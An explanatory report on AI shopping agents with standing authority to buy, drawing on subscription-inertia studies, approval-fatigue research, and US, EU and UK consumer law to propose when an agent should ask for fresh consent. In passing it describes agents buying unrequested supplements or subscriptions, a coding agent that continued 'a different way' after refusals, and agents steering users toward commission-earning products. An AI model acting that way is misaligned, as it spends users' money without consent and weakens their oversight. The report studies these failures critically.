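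The researchers counted only members who had paid no joining fee. These members could have left and rejoined later at little cost, so the possibility that they would start exercising again gave them little reason to keep paying.

The clubs also offered an annual contract, which expired unless the member renewed it. Monthly contracts renewed automatically, and monthly members were 17 percent more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months, even though annual members had visited more often at first.

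DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is overconfidence. In a small survey at a shopping mall, people expected to visit their gym 9.5 times in the next month, but members in the club records averaged 4.17. An AI agent that asked these people about their plans and bought a membership based on their answers would waste their money, even though it had understood the answers correctly.

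### The newspaper experiment

Card and gym records include only people who signed up, so they leave out anyone put off by the words "renews automatically". To include those people, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain ran an experiment with a large European newspaper (*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, 2026).

From May to August 2018, the newspaper showed trial offers to almost 1.39 million readers who had reached its paywall. For some readers, chosen at random, the trial would become a paid subscription unless they cancelled. For the rest, it would end unless they clicked once to renew. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost either nothing or €0.99. Anyone who stayed eventually paid €34.99 a month.

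During the trial period, 35 percent fewer readers subscribed when the offer renewed automatically. For several months afterwards, readers who got that offer still spent more days subscribed than the other readers, because those who had taken the trial didn't cancel. The difference then faded and reversed after about a year. Over the whole period, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23 percent.

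The newspaper could easily have missed this if it had looked only at people who took the trial. Among them, those with automatic renewal were 13 times as likely to become paying subscribers, which would have looked like a great success. Revenue per reader who saw the offer was about 2.5 cents higher with automatic renewal, but by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Miller and colleagues estimate that a subscriber who wanted to cancel had an 85 percent chance of failing to do so in any given month. At that rate, 38 percent would still be paying after six months and 14 percent after a year. The monthly figure is close to the average chance of not paying attention in the card study, which was 82 percent. Cancelling required a phone call, a letter, an email or a contact form, so the effort involved may explain some of the delay. But these subscribers weren't getting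 much for their money. More than half of those who stayed on after an automatically renewing trial didn't visit the website in the following two weeks.

According to the researchers' model, just under half of readers were likely to leave an unwanted subscription running, and about nine in ten of those expected that they would. The researchers inferred this partly from how many readers turned the offer down, and some may have done so out of general distrust. The researchers also found signs of lasting resentment, since some readers who would probably have become loyal subscribers stayed away long after the trial.

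Gym members seem to have been much worse at predicting their own behaviour. One reason may be that the gym study could include only people who had accepted a contract. People may also be more realistic about how much news they will read than about how often they will exercise.

The readers protected themselves by refusing the offer. If the agent accepts the seller's subscription, the owner in the dog food example never sees the offer and so can't refuse it. Even an owner who always avoids automatic renewals would end up with one.

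The same caution could affect whether people give an agent standing authority at all. Someone who knows they forget to switch things off may refuse an open-ended permission to shop but accept one that expires after three months. If shoppers behave like the newspaper's readers, a provider might gain users by offering permissions that expire.

### How much do unwanted subscriptions cost?

The UK government's *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts* (2026) estimates that 5.8 percent of active subscriptions, or 9.7 million contracts, are unwanted. They cost £1.6 billion a year, or about £14 a month each. About 3.6 million of them began as free or discounted trials. The government expects its new rules on reminders and cancellation to be worth £400 million a year to consumers.

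This estimate is hard to reconcile with the card study. British consumers spend about £26 billion a year on subscriptions, so the estimate implies that about 6 percent of that spending is on unwanted ones. But if inattention raises a service's revenue by 87 percent, it accounts for nearly half of the service's total revenue (0.87 ÷ 1.87).

The two estimates measure different things. Someone who still enjoys a service but wouldn't pay the current price if they thought about it counts as a loss in the card study, but might not call the subscription unwanted in a survey. People also can't report subscriptions they have forgotten, so survey estimates will be too low. The card study probably overestimates, because its revenue model assumes that nobody who leaves comes back. It also covers only ten services, with results ranging from 14 to 230 percent. The British figure is therefore better read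 as a cautious estimate of how many people know they are wasting money, and the American figure as a rough upper estimate of what sellers gain.

### When people stop reading the question

Asking more often would prevent some of these losses, but only if people read the question. When the same prompt appears again and again, people pay less attention to it, which psychologists call habituation. Cookie banners are a familiar example. Someone who wants to read a recipe clicks whatever makes the banner go away, so the click is weak evidence that they agree to tracking. (Many banners also make "accept" easier to find than "reject", so fatigue isn't the only cause.)

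The same problem occurs on phones and computers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. It also cites studies in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

Software developers were among the first people to work all day with AI agents that ask for permission. A coding agent may ask before it changes a file, runs a command or installs a program. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

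| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

Fewer than half of the volunteers said they read requests carefully, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. One interviewee felt that the agent stopped saving time when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said the requests worried them at first, but they stopped caring once the requests all looked alike.

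The last two rows are more encouraging because developers seem to save their attention for requests that look dangerous or out of place. A shopper might likewise glance at a request to buy the usual dog food but stop to read one for a subscription, if the two look different on the screen.

Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user refuses 70, the approval rate is 93 percent whether those 70 include all or none of the 50 requests that a careful user would refuse.

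Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI model to review the actions, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, even though people could write them calmly before the interruptions began.

Participants who could set rules had mostly chosen "ask", which left the decision until the agent wanted to act. A human explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The day was simulated, and people might be more careful with their own money. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who gives an agent standing authority and tells it to "check with me if you're not sure", because that safeguard depends on how much attention the user pays when the agent checks.

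Approvals are also poor evidence of what people want. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline. If a user approved the last 600 purchases without reading them, the agent has learned very little about the user's preferences. This is a problem for the Visa executive's idea that an agent might offer to stop checking after a thousand approvals, because the agent could be asking for more freedom when the user has already stopped supervising it.

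A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. One developer turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the work a different way. The developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. If the dog's owner rejects a joint supplement, the objection might be to that brand, to the price, or to buying any supplement before seeing the vet. An agent that then suggests a cheaper supplement is assuming the objection was to the price.

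Attentive users also need the right information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, argues that a person nominally "in the loop" must also understand the situation and be able to intervene. For example, even a careful reader can't object to a renewal term that the approval screen leaves out.

Because people have limited attention, asking them fewer questions can catch more mistakes. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes 20 purchases a month, one of them unwanted. If it asks about all 20 and the user properly reads half the questions, the user has a 50 percent chance of catching the mistake. If it instead asks only about the five purchases it is least sure of, these include the unwanted one 80 percent of the time, and the user properly reads 90 percent of the questions, the chance rises to 72 percent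 (0.8 × 0.9). The advantage disappears if the agent is bad at recognizing doubtful purchases. If the five include the unwanted one only half the time, the chance falls to 45 percent.

### Are shopping agents like subscriptions?

Standing authority is like a subscription in that it continues until someone ends it, and people who mean to end it may not get round to it. Suppose a user no longer wants an agent to buy groceries, but switching it off is as easy to neglect as cancelling a newspaper subscription. If the user has an 85 percent chance of not acting each month, the agent would keep shopping for an average of 5.7 months (0.85 ÷ 0.15).

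That may be too pessimistic, because groceries arrive at the door, while an unused newspaper subscription appears only on a bank statement. Digital purchases would be easier to miss than groceries.

The comparison works less well for individual purchases. A subscriber buys the same thing every month, so one question ("Do you still want this?") covers every purchase. A user who answers yes when an agent asks "Shall I keep shopping for you?" may be thinking of the dog food and not know that the agent has also started buying supplements. Varied purchases could also be harder to check, because an unfamiliar $35 charge might stand out among identical monthly payments but go unnoticed among 20 different ones.

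Evidence about developers is an imperfect guide to shoppers. A coding agent can ask for approval of a technical command every few seconds, whereas a shopping agent that makes 20 purchases a month would ask about a product and a price less than once a day. Shoppers might therefore tire of requests more slowly. But developers review work as part of their job, often with backups that let them undo an agent's mistakes, and many still approve requests with little scrutiny.

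Agents can also cancel subscriptions for their users, which book clubs and newspapers had no reason to do for their customers. An agent with access to a user's accounts could notice that nobody has opened the film service since March. Some companies already find and cancel unwanted subscriptions for a subscription fee, as Einav and colleagues point out.

Letting an agent cancel subscriptions on a prediction alone would be risky. By the British estimate, 5.8 of every 100 subscriptions are unwanted. An agent that judged 90 percent of each group correctly would cancel about 5 unwanted subscriptions and 9 wanted ones.

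If the agent asked before cancelling, people would need only a moment to prevent each of those 9 mistakes. The average person in Britain has about three subscriptions, so a yearly check would produce fewer than one question for every two people. Each unwanted subscription the check ended would save £14 a month. Asking more often is clearly worthwhile here, because people now get so few questions about their subscriptions that fatigue is unlikely.

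However, a provider may not want its agent to be thorough. If merchants pay the provider a commission on renewals, it loses money on each cancellation. Many agents are also sold by subscription, and a provider has little reason to point out that a user hasn't needed the agent for months.

None of the studies described here followed people whose agents bought a variety of things for them over several months, so they don't measure how quickly shoppers stop reading approval screens, how many unwanted purchases those screens prevent, or how long people leave an agent running after they have stopped wanting it. They also don't test whether an agent that can cancel subscriptions reduces how much people waste.

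A provider could find out by repeating the newspaper experiment, randomly giving some new users a permission that expires after three months and others one that lasts until they withdraw it. To measure attention, it could tell users that it will occasionally test them, then send a request for something they would clearly never buy and count how many approve it, without charging anyone.

Providers will get some evidence without running an experiment. When the cards that people have connected to their shopping agents expire, providers will be able to see how many users bother to enter the new number.

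## Do subscription and consumer rules cover an agent that buys for the user?

Standing authority resembles a subscription, but ROSCA, the US law on online subscriptions, probably covers only one of the four dog food purchases. ROSCA takes its definition of a negative option from the Telemarketing Sales Rule, under which an offer counts only if the seller interprets the customer's silence, or failure to cancel, as acceptance. When the agent orders a joint supplement, the shop charges for the one jar ordered and doesn't interpret anybody's silence. The provider's software treated the owner's silence as permission, but the provider isn't selling the supplement.

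### How far the comparison goes

The two situations feel much the same to the owner. Somebody else already has the card number, the purchase goes through without the owner doing anything, and the owner has to notice the charge and object.

An agent that has the owner's card, password and address creates the same problem as telemarketers who already had a customer's card number. ROSCA's remedy is to make a second seller ask for the full card number again, and people tend to notice when they type it. This remedy is weaker when an agent can supply the number instantly without the owner knowing.

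People can also lose privacy when they stay silent. ACLU (2026), a comment from the American Civil Liberties Union to the FTC, argues that unwanted subscriptions can let companies keep and profit from customers' data for longer. A forgotten shopping agent may have access to its user's email and calendar as well as their payment card.

The comparison with a book club fails because the club sells the books and gains when members forget to reply, while an agent's provider is supposed to work for the buyer, may earn nothing from a purchase, and often doesn't charge the card. Applying subscription law to everything an agent buys would also be impractical. ROSCA requires sellers to disclose all material terms before taking billing information, but nobody knows the terms of next month's purchases when a user sets up an agent.

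The comparison works better when one company is both provider and merchant. Suppose the pet shop runs the agent, and the owner has signed up for messages such as "We'll send a joint supplement on Friday unless you say no." A book club works the same way, so the 1973 rule may well apply. If the shop mails the supplement without any message, the 1970 law on unordered goods fits better. The shop knew that the owner had asked only for dog food, so it would struggle to show that the owner expressly requested the supplement, and the owner might be able to keep it without paying. Both arguments rest on the wording of old rules, not on rulings about AI agents.

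### The dog food subscription under ROSCA

When the agent accepts the shop's subscription offer, the shop treats silence as consent. ROSCA therefore applies to the shop, and the Act has no exception for orders placed by software. It is much less certain whether the shop has met its duties if only the agent saw the terms.

Suppose the order page reads "$45 a month, renews automatically, cancel at any time." The shop could argue that telling the agent counts as telling the owner. Section 5.03 of the Third Restatement generally treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows, if the information is material to the agent's duties. For example, a company can't escape a contract by arguing that only its purchasing manager read it.

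That argument has two weaknesses. First, if a program can't be a legal agent, it has no knowledge that the law could attribute to the owner, and nobody at the provider saw the page either. Second, the rule in section 5.03 stops principals from using agents to avoid inconvenient facts, whereas ROSCA is meant to ensure that people know about recurring charges before they pay them. If disclosure to software were enough, a shop could comply without any person finding out that the charges would recur.

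"Clearly and conspicuously" is also hard to define for software. Regulators usually ask whether an ordinary consumer would notice and understand a disclosure. A program that works from a web page's code can read pale grey small print as easily as a headline, but it may miss a warning that appears only in an image. A shop could therefore hide the terms from people and still disclose them to agents, or the reverse.

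Agents might be better than people at handling disclosures. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper on EU law for the think tank CERRE, Busch (2026) points out that agents can process far more information than a shopper can and pick out what matters to that person. An agent could check every renewal clause and reject any subscription its user hadn't asked for. But it has to act on what it finds, and the models that Shimizu and colleagues tested usually bought a product despite a warning in its description.

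The shop also needs the owner's express informed consent, which it might try to find in one of three places:

- **The agent's click.** If the agent is only a tool, the click may count as the owner's own act. But the owner doesn't know that the subscription exists, so it's hard to call this consent informed.
- **The original instruction.** The owner understood "keep ordering dog food when it runs low", but it doesn't mention recurring charges.
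- **A more specific instruction.** The owner might have said, "Subscribe if it saves at least 10 percent, costs no more than $50 a month and lets me cancel at any time." This is much better evidence of consent, though it might not cover a term the owner hadn't considered, such as a price rise after three months.

The shop actually has only the click and the original instruction, so it probably lacks the consent that ROSCA requires. This is an inference from the statute, and lawyers who have written about the problem mostly give advice or predictions. In *When AI Clicks "Pay"*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin asks whether an agent's "I agree" binds a user who has never visited the site. It advises merchants to make sure that a human is agreeing, for example with a CAPTCHA puzzle that keeps out bots, or that the user has expressly authorized the agent to accept the terms. Express authorization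 is more useful, because a person can solve a puzzle without reading anything about renewals.

In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) considers a very similar case, in which a household agent buys an equivalent replacement product and the merchant's terms turn the purchase into a subscription. Patel argues that the more discretion an agent has, the harder it is to say that the user agreed to the terms that came with its choice. The user might also have a stronger claim of procedural unconscionability (unfairness in how a contract was formed) than an ordinary online shopper. Courts often reject this claim from online shoppers because the shoppers could have read the terms before clicking, but an agent's user did not go through the checkout. Patel still expects courts to be reluctant to throw out standard terms on this ground alone.

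The owner might not get their money back even if the shop clearly violated ROSCA, because the FTC and state attorneys general enforce the Act and customers can't sue under it. The owner would have to rely on the shop's refund policy, contract law or a local rule such as New York City's, which might let them keep the food without paying. The shop might have an enforceable contract through apparent authority and still violate ROSCA by charging the card, because the Act requires the consumer's informed consent, and the shop's reasonable belief that the agent had permission doesn't meet that requirement.

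The shop must also provide a simple way to stop the charges. An agent can open an account and subscribe in seconds, and an owner who later wants to cancel may not have the password or even know the email address on the account. If the shop then demands a phone call and proof of identity, cancelling will be much harder than signing up. The ACLU wants the FTC to make companies justify each piece of information they demand for cancellation but did not need at sign-up. ROSCA doesn't require this, and the owner can't rely on the click-to-cancel rule because a court vacated it.

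### Who is the seller?

ROSCA's main duties fall on whoever charges the customer, or tries to, so the provider's position depends on how the money moves.

| Arrangement | Who charges the owner | Does ROSCA apply to the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop charges the card and pays the provider a commission | The shop | Probably not |
| The provider charges the card for the subscription and pays the shop | The provider | Probably |
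| The provider charges a monthly fee for the agent | The provider | Yes, for that fee |

A commission gives the provider a reason to prefer subscriptions, but it doesn't clearly make the provider responsible for them. A regulator could argue that the Telemarketing Sales Rule's definition of a seller includes anyone who "arranges for others to provide" goods in exchange for payment. A provider that earns $5 for each new subscriber seems to fit that description. This argument may fail, however, because ROSCA takes only its definition of a negative option from that rule.

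The FTC could instead use its general power against unfair and deceptive practices. If a provider promises to find the best deal but secretly favors subscriptions that earn it a commission, the FTC could bring a case without deciding who the seller is.

The agent's monthly fee is the easiest case because it is an ordinary online subscription. The FTC has taken action over subscriptions sold through apps, including Uber One and the financial assistant Cleo AI, which according to the ACLU runs on OpenAI's models. But someone who agrees to pay $20 a month for an agent hasn't agreed to pay for whatever it buys.

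### Buttons and withdrawal rights in the EU

EU law gives the owner stronger protection, and much of it applies to single purchases as well as subscriptions. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online shop must show the main features of the product, the total price and the length of the contract directly before the customer orders. The shop must also make sure the customer explicitly acknowledges that the order creates an obligation to pay, usually by pressing a suitably worded button. If it doesn't, the order does not bind the customer.

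Busch thinks it remains unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement or whether the user must confirm separately. Requiring separate confirmation would protect the owner from the subscription, but it would also make the owner's regular food order unenforceable if the agent had pressed the button. Shops might then refuse all orders from agents. Accepting the agent's acknowledgement would let it press a button whose purpose is to make a person stop and think.

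Some agents exchange data directly with a shop's systems through APIs, using standards such as the Agentic Commerce Protocol, so they never encounter an on-screen button. Busch argues that rules written for screens are structurally impossible to follow here, and asks whether the law should require equivalents in the data that agents exchange.

The directive also lets customers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period normally starts on delivery. An owner in Lyon could therefore send back the unopened joint supplement without proving that the agent lacked permission, though they would usually pay the postage. Since June 2026, online sellers have had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites, such as a button. Busch suggests a "withdrawal API" so that agents can use the right too.

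The right to withdraw protects the owner less well against a subscription. For regular deliveries, the 14 days generally run from the first delivery. If the first bag arrives on 1 March and the owner realizes only when another arrives on 1 April, the deadline passed more than two weeks earlier. The period can be up to 12 months longer if the shop failed to inform the customer of the right to withdraw, so it again matters whether informing the agent is enough.

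In a 2023 case about Sofatutor, an online tutoring service, the EU's Court of Justice held that customers whose free trial becomes a paid subscription normally have only one right to withdraw, but that they get another if the company didn't clearly tell them at the start that they would have to pay. The case didn't involve an AI agent, but a customer whose agent signed up for the trial could claim the second right by arguing that the company had told only the agent.

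Neither the button nor the withdrawal right addresses an agent that favors its provider's partners. Busch suggests that providers may need a duty of "loyalty by design" and a duty to disclose any commercial relationships that could affect an agent's choices. Existing EU rules on how sellers rank products probably cover agents' recommendations, but a user would struggle to find out why an agent chose one product over another.

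### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute (ELI), an organization of legal scholars and practitioners, has drafted rules for this kind of software. Its members adopted the *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* on 15 April 2025 (ELI, 2025). The rules have no legal force unless lawmakers enact them. They treat a digital assistant as a tool, not as a legal agent, and cover both the provider's contract with the user and the contracts the assistant makes with shops.

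Article 6 concerns the user's chance to stop a contract. According to ELI's (2025) summary of a webinar on the rules, providers must use a confirmation model, where the agent buys only if the user says yes, or an objection model, where it buys unless the user says no, or they must let users opt out entirely.

The choice between confirmation and objection matters most when the user misses a message. Suppose an agent proposes 20 purchases a month, and the user wants 19 of them. The user misses 40 percent of the messages but answers the rest correctly. With confirmation, the agent fails to make an average of 7.6 wanted purchases. With objection, it makes all the wanted purchases and an average of 0.4 unwanted ones. If a missed purchase costs the user $1 in inconvenience and an unwanted one costs $10 to return, the monthly cost is $7.60 with confirmation and $4 with objection.

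But if the unwanted purchase is a $45 monthly subscription that the user doesn't notice for three months, it costs $135. The expected cost of objection rises to $54, and confirmation is much better. A provider could sensibly use objection for ordinary groceries and confirmation for anything that renews. The objection model also treats silence as consent, so users need enough time to respond, and an hour's notice at three in the morning isn't enough.

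Providers must also disclose potential conflicts of interest with users (Article 12) and warn users when they become aware of problematic trading partners (Article 15).

Article 22 limits when the assistant's actions count as the user's, so the user may not be bound by an action they could not reasonably have expected. This looks more favorable to the dog's owner than the UNCITRAL model law, which protects a shop that had no reason to suspect a mistake. An owner who asked for dog food could argue that nobody would expect a joint supplement.

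The shop might reasonably object that it filled an ordinary order and had no part in choosing the software. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang raised this concern about fairness to traders. Tang also questioned whether treating assistants as tools avoids agency law, since the rules give them several agent-like features. Tang suggested too that some duties on providers could discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, welcomed the added legal certainty but warned that some of the rules may go too far.

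ELI has since begun a project with UNCITRAL on model contract terms for automated contracting and expects it to run until March 2027. Providers and shops could adopt such terms without waiting for a new law.

The most likely route to binding EU rules is the planned Digital Fairness Act. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) recommends that the Act fill gaps and simplify existing law, and covers subscriptions as a main topic. In July 2026, CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a summary of Busch's paper, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the expected date and called for the Act to clarify whether contracts made through agents are valid. The Act does not yet protect anyone, because the European Parliament and member states must still agree on it after the Commission publishes a proposal.

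### Existing law and new guidance in the UK

The UK has kept the 14-day right to cancel most online purchases, and its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 creates separate rules for subscriptions. Sellers will have to give clear information before sign-up, send reminders, make it easy to cancel and offer a further cooling-off period after some trials and renewals. The government had postponed the start of these rules until autumn 2026 at the earliest, and in 2026 it published its response to a consultation on how to implement them.

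Agents could make reminders less useful to people who forget their subscriptions. An agent that manages its owner's inbox may file a notice about dog food with the other receipts, leaving the owner no better informed than if the shop had sent nothing.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, has focused on businesses' existing duties. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. It also tells them to train agents to obtain any consent that consumer law requires. Businesses that break the law can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

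Most of the guidance concerns agents that businesses use to deal with customers, such as a program that handles refunds. A shopping agent works for the customer, but its provider is a business selling a service, so the same duties should apply to that service. In one of the CMA's examples, a company whose agent recommends deals must disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers.

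The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published on the same day, warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer users towards products that are more profitable but less suitable. It includes a case study of an agent that manages someone's shopping, subscriptions and everyday finances. Its suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions.

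These safeguards are illustrations, not legal requirements, and the CMA doesn't define a high-risk action. An owner can cancel a $45 dog food subscription, but one who forgets about it could keep paying. A provider that looks only at the first payment will underestimate that loss and might not treat the subscription as high-risk.

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings the CMA together with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications, has also addressed the subject. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that in April the forum described agents as blurring liability, consent and user control. According to the CMA, on 30 October the forum's members published a joint statement on how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents. These positions are compatible,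 because a law can apply to an agent's purchases even when regulators have no good way to monitor them.

### Does consumer law need a human reader?

Those who think existing law is largely sufficient can point out that it has adapted to new technology before. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that long-standing US statutes on electronic transactions already apply to agents' purchases. DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* reports that Karen Croxson, a senior CMA official, said at a parliamentary event that using AI does not change businesses' legal obligations. Patel expects judges to apply familiar contract rules to unfamiliar facts.

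ELI concluded in a December 2023 interim report that EU consumer law could handle digital assistants with minor changes to existing directives and design requirements for the assistants. By 2026 Busch, who helped lead that project, was describing compliance with screen-based rules as impossible for some agents. These positions are closer than they sound, because legislators could replace a button with an equivalent message between programs through a short amendment. Until they do, a shop that sells only through an API can't know how to comply.

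Bartholomew and Becher want broader changes because they think consumer law depends on a person deliberating at some point in the transaction. In The Regulatory Review, they propose standardized labels, verified by outside auditors, that show which sources an agent consults and whether it favors affiliated sellers. They would also let users take their preferences and purchase history to a competing agent, and require an off button for purchases with personal or political meaning, such as gifts.

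A label shown when users choose an agent has a better chance of reaching them than disclosures made during its later purchases, when they may be absent. But the label can describe only the agent's general habits, not specific future purchases, such as a dog food subscription in March. Bartholomew and Becher also accept that the technology may change faster than any new law, and propose that such laws expire unless legislators renew them.

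Twigg-Flesner (2025) argues in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* that the UK could use ELI's rules as a template. Twigg-Flesner helped lead the ELI project, so this is not an independent endorsement. Still, the model rules address a gap in subscription law. ROSCA can make the shop responsible for failing to get proper consent to a subscription, but it doesn't help with a one-time purchase of a jar of supplement that the shop sold in good faith. For that purchase, it would make more sense to place new duties on the agent's provider, which decides whether a search about a limping dog can lead to an order.

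For subscriptions, a smaller change might be enough. Lawmakers could require shops to send the renewal terms directly to the person who will pay, as well as to the agent, and to wait for that person's answer before charging. The shop would need a way to reach the user that the agent doesn't control, because an agent with access to the user's email could otherwise answer for them.

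## When should an agent have to ask again?

In the late 1990s, Microsoft researchers faced a harmless version of this problem with LookOut, a scheduling program. LookOut read each email a user opened in Outlook and estimated the chance that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz argued that such a program should choose the option with the highest expected value for the user.

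### A rule for acting or asking

Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. A simplified version is enough for most purchases. Let p be the chance that the user wants the purchase, h the harm if they don't, and a the cost of asking. Buying without asking causes an average harm of (1 − p)h, while asking prevents that harm but costs a. Asking is therefore better when

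(1 − p)h > a

At the earlier figure of 50 cents per question, the agent needs to be about 98.6 percent confident to buy the unreturnable $35 jar without asking, and 87.5 percent confident to buy an item that costs $4 to return.

Asking also has to be better than doing nothing. Suppose that buying a joint supplement the dog's owner wants saves the owner $5 worth of trouble, and that asking costs 50 cents. Asking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the owner wants the supplement exceeds 10 percent. So the agent should do nothing below 10 percent, ask between 10 and 98.6 percent, and buy above that. Horvitz derived two thresholds of this kind and let LookOut's users set them directly.

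The rule needs to change when the user has definitely asked for something but the agent may have misunderstood. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, assumes that asking would get the user what they wanted, so it counts the lost benefit as part of the cost of a mistake. If the right product is worth $5 to the user and the wrong one costs $4 to return, a mistake costs $9 and the threshold rises from 87.5 to 94.4 percent. This version suits the new brand of dog food because the owner did ask for food.

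### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the user's answer only as information. If the agent were certain that the owner wanted the supplement, (1 − p)h would be zero and the agent would never ask. But people who would have said yes could still object to not being asked, like the colleague who would gladly have lent his book.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether AI models know when to check with the user. It distinguishes asking for a missing fact ("Which of these two files do you mean?") from asking for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"). An agent may need permission even when it knows every relevant fact.

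*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent keep a ledger of what the user has permitted, separate from its estimates of what the user wants. The ledger records the permitted actions, their purposes and when the permission expires. It changes only when the user verifiably gives, alters or withdraws consent. An agent can't act outside the ledger, however confident it is, but it may ask the user to extend it. Tang and colleagues decided against penalizing unauthorized acts instead, because a large enough expected benefit could outweigh any penalty. On this approach, the act-or-ask rule applies only to acts that the user has already permitted.

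The distinction also affects what the agent should do before it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that searches for an answer itself and asks a person only after a certain number of failed searches, because a person's answer costs money and takes time. A shopping agent could likewise look through old receipts to find the dog's usual brand, but it can't find a permission that the owner never gave.

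Another weakness is that the agent supplies its own estimate of p, which may be badly calibrated. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) uses the robot's measured accuracy instead. In its example, if a robot diagnoses faults correctly 40 percent of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 from acting and 5.4 from asking, so it should ask. At 80 percent accuracy, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. To measure a shopping agent's accuracy, a provider could have it ask about a random 5 percent of the purchases it would otherwise make alone.

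A model that recognizes when it should ask may still not ask. Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 situations in two forms. In one, the model judged a proposed action, and in the other it carried out the task with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when carrying out the task. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The two forms differed in several ways, so Pochampally can't say what caused the drop, but a provider shouldn't rely on a model's answers about what it would do.

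The rule also applies to purchases one at a time. Suppose an agent is 90 percent confident that the user wants each of 100 small items, and each costs $4 to return. The expected loss per item is 40 cents, less than the 50 cents' worth of attention a question takes, so the agent buys them all. On average, the user has to return ten items and loses $40. Asking about every item would have taken $50 worth of attention, but a single question about the whole group might have prevented most of the loss.

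Finally, an average can hide a rare but serious loss. A purchase with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $400 also has an average loss of 40 cents. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a cap on the probability of a loss above a chosen size, and Tang and colleagues include a similar limit. If a user accepts at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing over $300, the agent would have to ask before making this purchase.

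### When to ask for fresh consent

*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that users should authorize an agent explicitly and for particular tasks, and should know in advance which actions need separate confirmation. No law or standard contains a full list of such actions for shopping agents. The seven triggers proposed here draw on agency law, subscription law, the evidence on predictions and several recent proposals.

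An agent should ask before taking a new kind of action because the user hasn't permitted it and because predictions are least reliable there. Pochampally's scenarios include a calendar change that the user either requested or didn't. The models were 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to take an action when the user hadn't requested it. Among the three computer science students who labelled the scenarios, votes for acting fell only from 80.6 to 52.8 percent. Three students can't represent users in general, but people may well tolerate unrequested help with a calendar. Spending their money is different, so an agent could have more freedom to prepare a purchase than to make it.

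An agent should ask its owner before taking on a new recurring obligation, even if the first payment is small. A free trial would pass any test based on price because it costs nothing on the day. If the agent subscribes without asking, it treats the owner's silence as permission to subscribe, and the shop then treats that silence as permission to renew. Asking also protects the shop, which needs the owner's express informed consent under ROSCA.

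A large or irreversible loss raises h and therefore the confidence the agent needs. A spending threshold should apply to the running total as well as to each purchase. Amazon once required a password for in-app charges above $20, but children could still spend any amount through smaller charges. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm an agent's work, suggests studying checkpoints that are mandatory for high-stakes actions regardless of the system's estimated accuracy.

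Whether a purchase is reversible can depend on the date. The owner can return an unopened jar until the shop's deadline, so a report that arrives the day after comes too late for a return. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests make clear whether the user can undo an action. Models don't respond to irreversibility consistently on their own. In Pochampally's tests, models took an action 17 to 63 percentage points less often when it was irreversible.

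An agent should have to ask again when an action involves sensitive data or other people's interests, whatever the price. Sending the vet's notes to an insurer for a quote spends nothing, but the disclosure can't be undone. An agent might also send an unrequested gift to the user's sister, who would be puzzled and might feel obliged to send one back. Pochampally's models acted about as often whether or not other people would see the result, so providers would need an explicit rule. The user's consent may not be enough either, since a user can't consent to the use of a neighbour's private messages.

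A commission can influence the agent's prediction of what the user wants, so a conflict of interest undermines its confidence score as well as its loyalty. But if nearly every merchant pays the provider, an agent that asked whenever a commission was involved would ask about nearly every purchase. It could instead ask only when it would switch from the user's usual product or seller and the provider would earn money from the switch. It should disclose the payment when it asks.

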